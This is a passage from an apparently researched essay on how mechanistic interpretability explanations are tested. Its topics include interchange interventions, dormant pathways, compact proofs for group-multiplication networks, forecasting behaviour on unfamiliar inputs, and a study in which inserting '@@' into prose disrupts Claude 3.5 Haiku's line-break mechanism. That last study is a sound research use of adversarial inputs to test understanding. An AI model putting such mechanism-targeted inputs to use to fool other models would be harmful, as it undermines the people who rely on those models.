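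Yavuz's results are broadly consistent with this. The neurons' effects were roughly additive, and separate subsets were much more common when the model's confidence in its answer was lower. They existed in 13 of 15 cases where the gap was below 4 points, and in only 4 of 13 where it was larger. Yavuz chose the cutoff of 4 after looking at some of the results, which makes the exact numbers less reliable. The study was also small, and Yavuz searched only among 12 preselected neurons, so other sufficient groups may exist elsewhere in the model.

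### Aligning an algorithm with an untrained network

Another way to check a test is to apply it to a case it should fail. An untrained network's weights are random, so a good test should not show that the network runs a sophisticated algorithm.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues tried this with interchange interventions in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025). Researchers often don't expect an algorithm's variables to correspond to single units, so they first use a reversible function, called an alignment map, to convert a layer's activations into new coordinates. They then swap some of those coordinates between two inputs, convert the result back into activations, and run the rest of the network. Most studies use a linear map, so they in effect look for a variable along some direction or set of directions. The underlying theory, causal abstraction, doesn't require the map to be linear.

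Sutter and colleagues proved that if we allow any reversible map, then under fairly mild assumptions we can align any network perfectly with any algorithm. One assumption is that different inputs always produce different activations. Suppose, for example, that a unit holds a + 2b for two binary inputs a and b. Its value is 0, 1, 2 or 3, depending on which of the four possible inputs the network received. The unit only stores the input, but a flexible map can label 1 and 2 "yes" and 0 and 3 "no", which makes the unit appear to compute XOR. A single threshold on the unit's value couldn't produce these labels, because the "yes" values lie between the two "no" values. After a swap, the map can also set the unit to whichever activation makes the rest of the network give the output that the algorithm requires, so the map is doing the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

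Experiments support this. Sutter and colleagues used flexible maps to reach an IIA of 100 per cent on indirect object identification in language models with random weights. They also aligned the algorithm with the smallest trained Pythia models, which can't do the task. These perfect scores give us very little information, like the cubic curve's perfect fit to four points.

Most published results are safer than this because they use linear maps. But researchers have found evidence that networks store some information in non-linear ways, which a linear map could miss. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow. They also found that simpler maps were enough for a perfect score as training progressed, so a map's complexity can provide information that its score doesn't. Researchers could partly address the problem by reporting how complex a map they needed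 and what the same kind of map scores on an untrained network.

### Interventions through dormant pathways

A linear map can also mislead. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that swapping activations along one direction can change the output through a dormant pathway, a part of the network that could affect the output but normally doesn't.

Three hidden units are enough to show how. Suppose a network receives a number x and returns it unchanged:

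- Unit A holds x, but the output ignores it.
- Unit B always holds 0, but the output would add twice its value.
- Unit C holds x, and the output adds it.

The output is therefore 2B + C, which equals x, and only C contributes to it. If the base run has x = 1 and the source run has x = 5, copying A, B or both from the source leaves the output at 1, because the output doesn't depend on A, and B is 0 in both runs.

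But suppose a researcher searches for a direction and chooses the average of A and B. This average is 0.5 in the base run and 2.5 in the source run. To copy the source average into the base run without changing the difference between the two units, the researcher has to add 2 to each, so that A becomes 3 and B becomes 2. The output is now 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the direction held x. The same happens for any pair of inputs, so the IIA is 100 per cent. The direction succeeds by combining a unit that holds the information but doesn't affect the output with one that affects the output but normally holds no information.

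Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, whose method searches for directions like these, replied in 2024. According to Méloux and colleagues, one argument in the reply was that an explanation found this way still serves its purpose because it lets people predict and manipulate the network. Méloux and colleagues think the two sides had different goals, and that making this explicit resolves the dispute.

That is partly right, because someone who only wants to change the output from 1 to 5 can do it with the average of A and B. But the explanation makes false predictions about other interventions. If the average of A and B carried x to the output, the network should still work after we set C to zero, but it would return 0 for every input. A researcher could also have noticed that copying all of A and B leaves the output unchanged, while copying one mixture of them changes it. So we have reason to reject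 this explanation even if we judge it purely by its predictions, as long as we test more than one kind of intervention.

### Predicting when a feature is active

Researchers also use prediction to judge verbal descriptions of single components. The usual method comes from *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, which Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2023. They showed GPT-4 passages marked with how strongly a neuron in a smaller model responded to each word, and asked it to describe what the neuron responds to. GPT-4 then used only that description to predict the neuron's activation on each word of new text. The main score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations, so a perfect description scores 1 and a useless one about 0. Most neurons in GPT-2 XL scored poorly, but more than 1,000 of the roughly 300,000 scored at least 0.8.

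Researchers later applied versions of this method to the features found by sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is an additional network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list, in the hope that each direction has one clear meaning. Thomas Heap and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on ordinary Pythia models and on versions with random weights, which had learned nothing. The features from both had similar average scores.

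The descriptions of the random models' features weren't necessarily wrong. Even a network with random weights gives different activations for different words, so a sparse autoencoder can find a direction that is active whenever a particular word appears. "Responds to this word" is then a true description that predicts the feature's activity very well, but it isn't evidence that the model has learned anything. We therefore can't infer from a trained model's high average score how much of what we are describing comes from training, unless we know what a random model would have scored.

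This is a good reason to include random models as a baseline, but not to dismiss every description, because an average score can hide differences in kind between descriptions. If a feature in a trained model responds to an idea expressed in many different words, a description that predicts its activity is more impressive than one that names a single word, even if both have the same score.

### Showing that a part matters and showing what it does

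*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a part's causal relevance from its causal role. A part is causally relevant if changing it changes the behaviour. Its causal role is the job it does in the computation. The same experimental result can be consistent with several jobs.

One of their examples comes from research on zebra finches. Briefly silencing a certain region of the bird's brain impairs its singing immediately. Permanently destroying the region also impairs the singing, but the bird later recovers. The recovery suggests that the brief silencing disrupted other circuits further along, so that experiment shows that the region is causally relevant but not that it produces the song. As with the backup attention heads in language models, the effect of removing a part depends on how the rest of the system reacts as well as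 on what the part does.

In a separate experiment, Yavuz tested a language model, Qwen3-0.6B, on ten questions about capital cities, each with two options such as Paris and Stockholm. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27 per cent, while zeroing 12 random neurons made almost no difference. Adding up the selected neurons' individual effects accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in the effect of zeroing each of their 4,096 subsets. Zeroing the same 12 neurons had a similar effect on ten new questions.

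These neurons couldn't have carried the information about which city to choose, even though the evidence that they store capital cities meets most of the standards researchers apply to circuits. When Yavuz replaced their activations with those from a different question about capitals, it had almost no effect, because the activations were nearly the same whatever the question was. Zeroing the neurons removed a steady signal that the model needed, though the signal's purpose remains unknown.

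Someone with the wrong idea of what these neurons do could still have predicted the effects of removing them, as with the supposed *Donkey Kong* transistors. Hu and colleagues recommend stating what a part supposedly does, then working out which quantities an intervention should change and which it should not. If the neurons had stored the answer, activations from a question about Sweden should have moved the model away from Paris.

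## Two rival explanations of the same network, judged by proofs

In 2023, two groups of researchers published different explanations of small networks that had the same design and task. Both groups supported their explanations with detailed evidence, including the effects of removing parts of the network. A third group later tried to settle the disagreement by comparing how much each explanation helps someone prove about the network.

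### Combining shuffles

The task is to combine permutations, which are rearrangements of a set of objects. Five cards in a row, for example, have 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible rearrangements, including leaving them alone. Doing one rearrangement and then another always has the same effect as a single one of the 120, and for every rearrangement, one of the 120 undoes it. Mathematicians call a collection with these properties a group.

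The network receives two shuffles and has to name the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing both in turn. Each shuffle is given only as one of 120 labels, so nothing in the input shows that it is a shuffle. Each of the 128 units in the hidden layer adds a number that depends on the first shuffle to a number that depends on the second, and changes any negative total to zero. The output layer then gives each of the 120 possible answers a score. There are 120 × 120 = 14,400 possible inputs, and after long training on some of them, the networks get nearly all 14,400 right.

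### The matrix account

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) concluded that these networks multiply matrices, which are square tables of numbers. A representation assigns a matrix to each shuffle so that multiplying the matrices for two shuffles gives the matrix for their combination. The simplest representation of the five-card shuffles uses 5 × 5 matrices of zeros and ones that record where each card moves. The networks mostly use a 4 × 4 version that carries the same information.

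On this account, the network looks up the matrices for its two inputs and multiplies them. For each possible answer, it then multiplies the result by the matrix that undoes that answer and adds up the numbers on the diagonal. With the 5 × 5 matrices, this sum is the number of cards that end up where they started. If the answer is right, undoing it puts all five cards back, so the sum is 5. If it is wrong, at most three cards are back in place, so the sum is at most 3, and the right answer always has the highest sum.

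Chughtai and colleagues had several kinds of evidence for this. In the network they studied most closely, two patterns predicted by the algorithm accounted for 84.8 per cent of the variation in the output scores. One came from the 4 × 4 matrices and the other from a simpler rule about whether a shuffle is "odd" or "even", which both groups agree the networks use. The weights that read the inputs could have varied in 120 independent ways but varied in only 17, the 16 needed for the matrices plus the 1 needed for the odd-or-even rule.

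They also recovered the matrix for the combined shuffle almost exactly from the hidden units. Removing that information raised the network's error score from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than the 4.79 it would get by guessing. Removing everything else from the hidden units did not increase the error. They found similar results for seven groups and two network designs.

### The coset account

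In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander, Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment and concluded that the networks don't multiply matrices. They thought each hidden unit detects a much simpler property, such as whether the combined shuffle moves the card in place 5 to place 1.

The 24 shuffles that keep the card in place 5 where it is form a subgroup, a smaller group inside the larger one. The 24 shuffles that move that card to place 1 form a coset of the subgroup, as do the 24 for each of places 2, 3 and 4. The subgroup is itself a coset, so five cosets divide up all 120 shuffles.

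In one of their examples, a unit needs to know only two things. The first shuffle moves the card in place 5 to some place k, and the second shuffle moves the card in some place m to place 1. The combined shuffle moves the card from 5 to 1 only if k and m are the same. The unit adds two numbers:

(2k − 6) + (6 − 2m) = 2 × (k − m)

If k and m are both 3, the total is 0 and the unit stays off. If k is 5 and m is 2, the total is 6 and the unit turns on, which rules out every answer that moves the card from 5 to 1. If k is 2 and m is 5, the total is −6, which the unit turns into 0, so it wrongly stays off. Stander and colleagues suggested that other units with the signs reversed detect these cases. There are 25 questions of this kind, one for each pair of starting and finishing places, and together their answers identify the combined shuffle.

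They trained 128 networks on shuffles of five objects and 100 on shuffles of six. In more than 99 per cent of the hidden units, the number a unit receives from a shuffle depended at least partly on which coset of some subgroup the shuffle belongs to, and usually on almost nothing else. Removing the units without this pattern left 126 of the 128 five-object networks as accurate as before.

The coset account also explains most of the evidence for the matrix account. Suppose the network scores an answer by counting how many of these cosets the answer shares with the true combination. Two shuffles share such a coset each time they move a card to the same place, so the count is the number of cards on which they agree. This number equals the sum of the diagonal in the matrix account. Perfect versions of the two algorithms would therefore give every answer the same score on every input, and no test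 of outputs could tell them apart, as with the two XOR algorithms.

### What the interventions left undecided

Stander and colleagues therefore tested their predictions by changing the networks. If units work by making two numbers cancel, reversing the sign of one number should ruin the network, and reversing both should have no effect. Replacing the rule that turns negative totals into zero with one that makes them positive should help, because a single unit would then catch both k > m and k < m. All three predictions held. The last change cut the average error score from about 0.000002 to less than a trillionth, and Stander and colleagues noted that the matrix account did not predict this improvement.

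Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, then made the same changes to networks that could not use cosets. These networks add numbers on a clock with 53 hours. Because 53 is prime, the group's only subgroups are itself and the one containing only zero, so it has no useful cosets.

| Change to the network | Accuracy, five-object shuffles | Accuracy, 53-hour clock |
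|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the numbers for the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Reverse one sign | 0% | 0% |
| Make negative totals positive | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise that averages +1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise that averages −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

Both columns show the same pattern of results. The interventions could have refuted the coset account, so passing them is some evidence for it, but networks that use a different algorithm pass them too. Each intervention affects every unit at once, which may be why they test only general features of the network. Changing one unit's input from the value for one coset to the value for another would have tested the disputed claim more directly.

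### A third account

Wu and colleagues proposed an account that includes parts of both earlier ones. If the corners of a tetrahedron are numbered 1 to 4, each shuffle of four objects corresponds to a turn or reflection of the tetrahedron that rearranges its corners in the same way. For five objects, the corresponding shape has five evenly spaced corners in four dimensions, and the 4 × 4 matrices move those corners.

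If we call one direction "up", each corner has a height. In the example above, the heights are 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. Each hidden unit compares the heights of two corners, one that depends on the first shuffle and one that depends on the second. This is still the coset test, but Wu and colleagues add that all 25 units use the same heights and have equal influence, and that the output weights follow from the same five corners.

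With these additions, we can show that the algorithm works. After the first shuffle, each card is in some middle place. For any possible answer, we can work out the middle place from which the second shuffle would carry each card to its position in that answer. If the answer is right, every card is already in its required middle place, and the network deducts nothing. If the answer is wrong, at least one card is lower than its required place, and the network deducts the difference in height. With the heights in the example, the right answer scores 8 (in suitable units) and no wrong answer scores more than 6.

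The calculation also removes the problem of units that wrongly stay off, because these mistakes cancel out across all 25 units. The network therefore doesn't need extra units with reversed signs. The same cancellation explains why it helps to make negative totals positive, which roughly doubles the remaining signal.

Wu and colleagues proved that a unit's weights fit their description if and only if they fit both of the earlier ones, so both earlier groups were right about individual units. But neither group had explained how the units work together. Chughtai and colleagues had not shown how units that only add numbers and cut off negative totals could multiply matrices. Stander and colleagues had not explained why a unit uses one set of values rather than another that would cancel equally well, and they didn't mention a constant that the network adds to each answer's score.

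### Turning an explanation into a proof

To find out how complete an explanation is, Wu and colleagues used it to prove a minimum accuracy for the network. Anyone can find the exact accuracy by running all 14,400 inputs, but that requires no understanding. Their idea was that a good explanation should provide a shortcut. They wrote a program called a verifier, which takes a network and an explanation of it and works as follows:

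1. It builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. It calculates the idealised network's margin, which is how far the right answer's score is above the best wrong answer's.
3. It calculates a limit on how far the real network's scores can be from the idealised ones.
4. It counts the inputs for which the margin is larger than this distance. The real network must get all of them right.

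Suppose the idealised network gives the right answer a score of 8 and every wrong answer at most 6, so the margin is at least 2. If each of the real network's scores can differ from these by at most 0.7, the right answer gets at least 7.3 and a wrong one at most 6.7, so the real network is right. If the scores can differ by up to 1.2, the right answer might get only 6.8 and a wrong one 7.2, so the real network isn't guaranteed to be right, although it may well be.

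The shortcut comes mainly from the second step. In the idealised network the margin is the same for every input, because the deductions depend only on how an answer differs from the correct one. The verifier can therefore calculate the margin from a single input. The number of calculations grows with the square of the number of shuffles, whereas it would grow with the cube if the verifier tried every input.

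With the verifier, a wrong explanation can't make a network look better than it is. If the explanation is wrong, the idealised network will usually be far from the real one, and the verifier will guarantee little or nothing. Searching for a circuit that matches a network's outputs lacks this safeguard, because trying more candidates makes a lucky match more likely. Wu and colleagues ran their automatic search for an explanation several times on each network and kept the best result, but this could not have produced a false guarantee.

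### The results for five objects

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on shuffles of five objects. The verifier based on their own explanation guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for 45 of them. It took 0.75 seconds on average, while trying every input took 2.20 seconds. The guaranteed accuracy was near 100 per cent for about half of the networks and 0 per cent for most of the rest.

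Wu and colleagues examined the failures and found that many of these networks did work differently. In some, the units did not all use the same direction as "up". In others, some of the 25 comparisons were missing. Forty-five networks differed from the account in one of these ways. For the other 55, the average guarantee was 91.7 per cent. The proofs had therefore helped the researchers find networks they didn't yet understand, even though nearly all of these networks gave the right answers.

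The coset account produced no useful guarantee for any network. Wu and colleagues trained new networks without the constant that Stander and colleagues had left out, but this didn't help. They describe no verifier for the matrix account, probably because it doesn't specify how the units do the multiplication, which leaves it unclear what idealised network to build. The proofs therefore tested only two of the three accounts.

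The coset verifier's failure also does not show that the coset account is false. The account doesn't specify some of the network's numbers, and a proof has to cover the worst case for anything unspecified. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been harsher than necessary. A tight guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation, but a loose one could result from a weakness in either the explanation or the proof.

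The third account was also less successful for networks trained on other sets of shuffles. By the same inspection, it did not fit 48 per cent of networks trained on shuffles of four objects, or 78 per cent of those trained on only the "even" shuffles of five. Wu and colleagues also tried to prove limits on the networks' error scores, which reflect confidence as well as accuracy, but could not get meaningful limits.

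### Where compact proofs came from

The method comes from Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer uses one attention head, which gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one and then copies whatever it attends to.

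Running all 64⁴ (about 17 million) possible inputs takes roughly 140 trillion arithmetic operations and gives the networks' true accuracy, which averaged 99.92 per cent. A proof that treats the network's parts separately checks only lists with at most three different numbers. It takes about 34 million operations and guarantees an accuracy of 95.3 per cent on average. Proofs that also rely on how attention increases with the size of a number take about 2 million operations, but the best of them guarantee only about 70 per cent.

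Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs generally relied on more knowledge of the mechanism. They also compared networks using the same type of proof, and found tighter guarantees for those whose attention more closely fitted the simplified description. This supports using the guarantee to measure how faithful an explanation is.

They also identified the main obstacle to using the method on larger networks. Any simplified description leaves small errors, and a proof has to allow for them all adding up in the worst way. Suppose there are 100 errors of 0.01 each. If they are unrelated, and some are positive and some negative, their total will typically be about 0.1. But if we can't prove that they are unrelated, we have to allow for a total of 1, which could be enough to make the guarantee worthless. In one part of their transformers, which had a single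 layer compared with the dozens in language models, the worst case was orders of magnitude larger than the true error.

Sampling can estimate a network's accuracy with much less computation than these proofs need. If we test 300 random pairs of shuffles and the network gets them all right, we can be about 95 per cent confident that its accuracy is above 99 per cent, because a less accurate network would pass less than 5 per cent of the time. That takes about 2 per cent of the work of running every input, while Wu and colleagues' verifier took about a third of the time needed to run them all. A proof provides certainty, which matters when failures are rare but serious, but for these small networks its main value is as a test of the explanation.

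### Charging for length

Judging explanations by compact proofs still tests prediction, since an explanation does well only if the real network behaves almost as the explanation implies. But this test also favors proofs that are shorter and need less computation. The simulator of the 6502 chip predicts everything, but it corresponds to the longest proof available, the one that runs every input. Taking computation into account therefore distinguishes someone who can only run the simulator from someone who knows about adders.

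Proofs don't separate explanations that differ only in wording. "This unit tests for a coset" and "this unit compares the heights of two corners" can describe the same weights. A proof can show that the weights have a certain structure, but we still have to decide what to call that structure.

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that funded Gross and colleagues' project, has proposed related tests that don't require proof. One is surprise accounting, which adds the length of an explanation to the surprise that remains once we accept it, both measured in bits. Suppose a network answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly. Without an explanation, its success is as surprising as correctly guessing 1,000 coin tosses, which is 1,000 bits of surprise. An explanation that takes 200 bits to write down and leaves 100 bits of surprise has a total of 300. A list of all the answers leaves no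 surprise but takes 1,000 bits to write down, so its total is no better than having no explanation.

The centre has also proposed that understanding a network should let us estimate its average behaviour at least as accurately as sampling does with the same amount of computation. By that standard, reducing the computation to a third of what trying every input requires is not enough. Gross and colleagues themselves suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of typical behaviour, so that unrelated errors can cancel. But such an estimate can be wrong, so a bad explanation could sometimes score well.

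### A list of explanatory virtues

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, use the dispute over shuffles to argue that the field needs agreed standards for choosing between explanations. They collect standards from several philosophers of science, including Thomas Kuhn and David Deutsch, and give most of them a formula. The most relevant here are:

accuracy = probability of the data used to build the explanation, if the explanation is true

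fruitfulness = probability of new data, if the explanation is true

score for being hard to vary = log(accuracy) − complexity

Accuracy and fruitfulness correspond closely to Douglas's distinction between accommodation and prediction. An explanation is hard to vary if every small change to it lowers the last score. Suppose an explanation gives the data a probability of 1/1,024 (−10 in log base 2) and takes 50 bits to state. Its score is −10 − 50 = −60. If we add a special exception that raises the probability to 1/64 but takes another 20 bits, the score falls to −6 − 70 = −76. If the exception took only 3 bits, the score would rise to −6 − 53 = −59, so the original explanation would not be hard to vary.

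This formula is a good defence against patching an explanation whenever it fails, but it can't settle a dispute between very different explanations. It compares an explanation only with slight variations of itself, so two rivals can both be hard to vary.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate compact proofs highly because these proofs reward accuracy and simplicity together and generally require a causal mechanism. Jaburi also worked on the proofs about shuffles, so their endorsement is not independent. They accept that nobody knows how to get informative proofs for much larger networks.

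### Is simplicity evidence of truth?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi count simplicity among the virtues that make an explanation more likely to be true, but they describe how to measure it as an open question. Possible measures include the number of things an explanation mentions, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that generates it. These can rank explanations differently. Méloux and colleagues also found that the smallest circuit isn't necessarily the right one.

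In the shuffling networks, simplicity helped predict what a network would learn only when researchers measured it by what the network has to build, not by matrix size. Chughtai and colleagues expected networks to learn representations with smaller matrices more often, and were surprised to find one 4 × 4 representation much more often than another of the same size. Wu and colleagues explained that the more common one moves around a set of five corners, which takes 25 units, while the smallest set for the other has ten corners and takes 100. When they ranked all the representations by number of corners, the order matched how often networks learn them.

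I think the shortness of an explanation is evidence that it is true when something independent checks it. The verifier can skip most of the inputs only if the network really has the regularity that the explanation describes, or something very close to it. We then don't have to assume that networks are simple, because the proof would fail if this one were not. Without such a check, a preference for simple explanations rests partly on an assumption about how training works. That assumption is reasonable, since training often penalises large weights, and the networks without a shared "up" direction tended to have larger weights and higher error scores. But anyone who accepted the third account for all 100 networks because of its simplicity would have been wrong about 45 of them.

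## Forecasting what a network will do on new kinds of input

The proofs about shuffling networks covered all 14,400 possible inputs, so no input could be new. Language models constantly receive text unlike anything their developers tried, and an explanation that fits the familiar cases may fail on such text. Several groups have therefore tested whether people who study a network on familiar inputs can forecast what it will do on unfamiliar ones.

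### Two rules that fit the same training data

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to label strings of brackets as true or false. Two rules could have produced the labels. The equal-count rule accepts a string if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from left to right, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones. Every training string either passed both rules or failed both, so a model could label them all correctly by following either rule.

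The string)( separates them:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket | ( | ) | ) | ( |
| Opening minus closing brackets so far | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The string has two brackets of each kind, so the equal-count rule accepts it. The nesting rule rejects it because the running total falls below zero at the third bracket.

All 270 models reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on strings of the kind they were trained on. Li and colleagues then gave them 1,000 strings on which the rules disagree. Sixty-six models accepted every string, as the equal-count rule does. Twenty-eight rejected at least 90 per cent of them, but only three rejected them all, as the nesting rule does. Many of the others fell in between.

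Eighteen models followed a rule that nobody had anticipated, accepting any string whose first bracket was an opening one. That rule gets half of the false training strings wrong, so these models can't have been relying on it for familiar strings, and tests on those strings didn't reveal it. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule was left over from early in training and that the models had learned to override it only on the kind of string they trained on.

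### Reading the rule off a model's attention

Each model gives its answer at a marker after the last bracket, and from there every attention head spreads its attention over the brackets in the string. Li and colleagues call a bracket a violation if the closing brackets outnumber the opening ones at that point, as they do at the third position above. They looked for heads that gave every violation more attention than every non-violation, or the reverse. They counted a head as hierarchical if it did this on at least 80 per cent of the familiar strings that contained both kinds of bracket. Comparing totals doesn't require locating violations, so a hierarchical head is a hint that the model follows the nesting rule.

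These heads came in two main types. Violation-detecting heads consistently attend to the violations. Sign-matching heads attend to the violations if the string ends on one, and to the other brackets if it doesn't. Most models with a hierarchical head had the sign-matching type.

Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96 per cent of those with a hierarchical head leaned towards the nesting rule, meaning that they rejected more than half of the new strings. But about a third of the models that leaned that way had no such head, so its absence was much less informative than its presence. The one-layer models had no hierarchical heads, and none of them learned the nesting rule.

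Li and colleagues also studied 79 larger transformers that turn statements into questions. In training, "My dog does like the ravens that do dance" becomes "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" A model can get this right by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. The two rules give different questions for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance." Moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?", while moving the main one gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?" This time the marker was a head in the first three layers that reliably put more than a fifth of its attention on the main clause's auxiliary.

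Fifty-nine of the 79 models had such a head, and 76 per cent of those favoured the grammatical rule on new sentences. The published figures imply that about 53 of all 79 models, or 67 per cent, favoured that rule. Someone who used the marker would have been right about 57 times, only about four more than someone who forecast the grammatical rule for every model.

### A pattern that works against the rule it forecasts

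Li and colleagues tested whether the hierarchical heads in the bracket models carry out the nesting rule. They forced every head to spread its attention evenly over the string, which erases any pattern in where it attends. If the heads carry out the rule, the models should then reject fewer of the new strings.

Models with violation-detecting heads did reject fewer inputs, but those with sign-matching heads rejected more. The sign-matching pattern was about as good an indicator of the nesting rule as the violation-detecting pattern, yet it made the models worse at following that rule. Li and colleagues found the same thing when they flattened one head at a time and when they replaced each head's attention with its average pattern. In the question-forming models, removing the marker heads' patterns changed the results on new sentences by less than one percentage point on average.

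The forecasts in the bracket study relied on how heads behave on familiar strings, but this comparison sorts the heads by how they behave on new ones. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings favoured violations on new strings. When Li and colleagues sorted heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, models with either type tended to reject fewer new strings after the ablation. The study is therefore good evidence that a pattern can accompany a rule and still work against it, but weaker evidence that the marker available in advance was one of those patterns.

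The ablations also had very different effects on familiar and new strings. Flattening the attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 per cent on average, and the size of a model's drop correlated only weakly (0.24) with the effect on new strings. A researcher who ran the ablation only on familiar strings would have concluded that the attention patterns hardly matter. Li and colleagues suggest that other parts of the model can compensate on familiar inputs but are less reliable on new ones.

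### Would the marker work on a model trained differently?

Li and colleagues defend their approach on instrumentalist grounds. They hold that a description of a model's internals is good enough if it forecasts behaviour, whether or not the parts it describes produce that behaviour. They point out that geneticists usefully link red hair to people's tolerance of painkillers without first tracing a mechanism. They want AI models to have something like the tolerances that engineers publish for an instrument, so that users know where it may fail.

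A correlation across one population of models may not hold for a model trained differently. Li and colleagues provide some evidence on this. They fitted several forecasting methods on part of the population and tested them on the rest, first with a random split and then with one combination of depth and weight decay (a penalty on large weights during training) left out of the fitting. The scores are AUROCs, here the chance that a method ranks a random nesting model above a random non-nesting one, so guessing would score 0.5.

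| What the forecaster knows | Random split | Unseen combination |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model has a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general statistics about attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, number of heads and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

In the random split, knowing only how each model was trained gave better predictions than looking inside it. With an unseen combination, knowing the training was almost no help, while predictions from the internal evidence became less accurate but stayed well above chance. This partly answers the worry, but only for modest changes, because the models still shared a basic design, a task and a training set. When Li and colleagues trained LSTMs (an older kind of network without these attention heads) on the same task, every one leaned towards the nesting rule, and a forecaster would have had no marker to look for. Developers also don't train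 hundreds of copies of a leading language model, so there may be no population in which to measure a marker's error rate.

None of the statistics in the middle row of the table, such as how much attention falls on the last tenth of the string, refers to nesting, yet they forecast slightly better than the hierarchical heads did. The idea that a head "tracks violations" helped the researchers find a marker they could understand, but the forecasts didn't depend on it, so their success is little evidence that it correctly describes what the head does.

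### Causal features as forecasters

The bracket study compares models, while *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) compares features inside a single model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It found that causal features best forecast whether the model would answer a question correctly, on five tasks with two unfamiliar variations of each. In one task, for example, the model has to say whether an item's price falls between two limits, and one variation changes how the currency is written in the prompt.

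For each task, they took an algorithm that earlier researchers had proposed and used interchange interventions to find where the model stores its intermediate values. Their main method, counterfactual simulation, then works as follows:

1. Run the model on the new question and save the activations that hold an intermediate value.
2. Insert those activations into several familiar questions that the model gets right.
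3. Check whether each output changes as the algorithm says it should.

If the outputs change correctly, the model has probably computed the intermediate value correctly, so the method predicts a right answer. The table compares the method with the model's own confidence (the best of several versions) and with a probe on the last word or symbol of the prompt. The scores are again AUROCs.

| Unfamiliar variation | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
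|---|---|---|---|
| Price limits, different currency format | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Indirect objects, names from another language | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.997 |
| Factual recall, different worked examples | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Following an instruction, greater length | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

Counterfactual simulation scored highest on eight of the ten variations. Many features that play no causal role also forecast errors well on familiar questions, but few of them did so on unfamiliar ones. We would expect this if those features had only happened to accompany right answers in the familiar data.

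But some features in the model's early layers forecast poorly even though their very high interchange intervention accuracy showed that they had a causal role. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model computes these features easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions on 57 subjects, the causal methods overall forecast no better than the model's confidence did. The only mechanism the researchers could describe there was for handling the multiple-choice format, which explains little about how the model answers questions on law or algebra.

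Huang and colleagues also address a different problem from Li and colleagues, who forecast a model's behaviour without running it on any new string. Counterfactual simulation needs the model's activations on each new question, and by then the model's answer is already available. The method can flag doubtful answers when nobody has an answer key, but a developer can't use it to find out in advance which kinds of question will cause problems.

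### Designing an input to fool a model

A person who understands a mechanism should be able to work out how to make it fail. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) tried this on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model from Anthropic, after studying how it places line breaks in fixed-width text. According to their account, certain attention heads attend to the previous line break, the model counts the characters since then, and other heads compare the count with the length of earlier lines. In their main example, 42 characters of a 50-character line are already full and the next word, "aluminum", doesn't fit. The model gives a line break a probability of 0.79.

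Gurnee and colleagues then looked at what the counting heads do in other kinds of text. In records of changes to computer code, where "@@" separates sections, the heads sometimes attended to "@@" instead of the previous line break. The researchers therefore inserted "@@" into the ordinary prose of their example, without changing the length of the line. This disrupted the model's prediction of a line break, and the heads split their attention between the last line break and the "@@".

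To check whether any odd pair of characters would confuse the model, the researchers tried 180 pairs in the same places. Most lowered the probability of a line break only moderately, and it remained the top prediction. A few lowered it much more, and most of those looked like pieces of code. Pairs that drew more of the heads' attention also tended to lower the probability more.

This is better evidence than a correct forecast of an output alone, because the researchers also correctly forecast what would happen inside the model. Few people would have thought to put "@@" in a sentence about metals without knowing about those heads. But the account of line-breaking didn't imply that "@@" would work. The researchers got the clue from watching the heads process code, and someone who had studied them only on prose would have had no reason to expect the failure. This is also a single success on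 an input the researchers picked, so we can't tell from it how often such forecasts are correct.

### A circuit on prompts where its algorithm should fail

Researchers have run more tests of this kind on the circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small than on most circuits. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes it as 26 attention heads that carry out three steps: find all the names in the text, remove any name that appears twice, and output the one that remains. For "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", that leaves "Mary". When the circuit was run on its own, its average lead for the right name over the wrong one was 87 per cent of the full model's.

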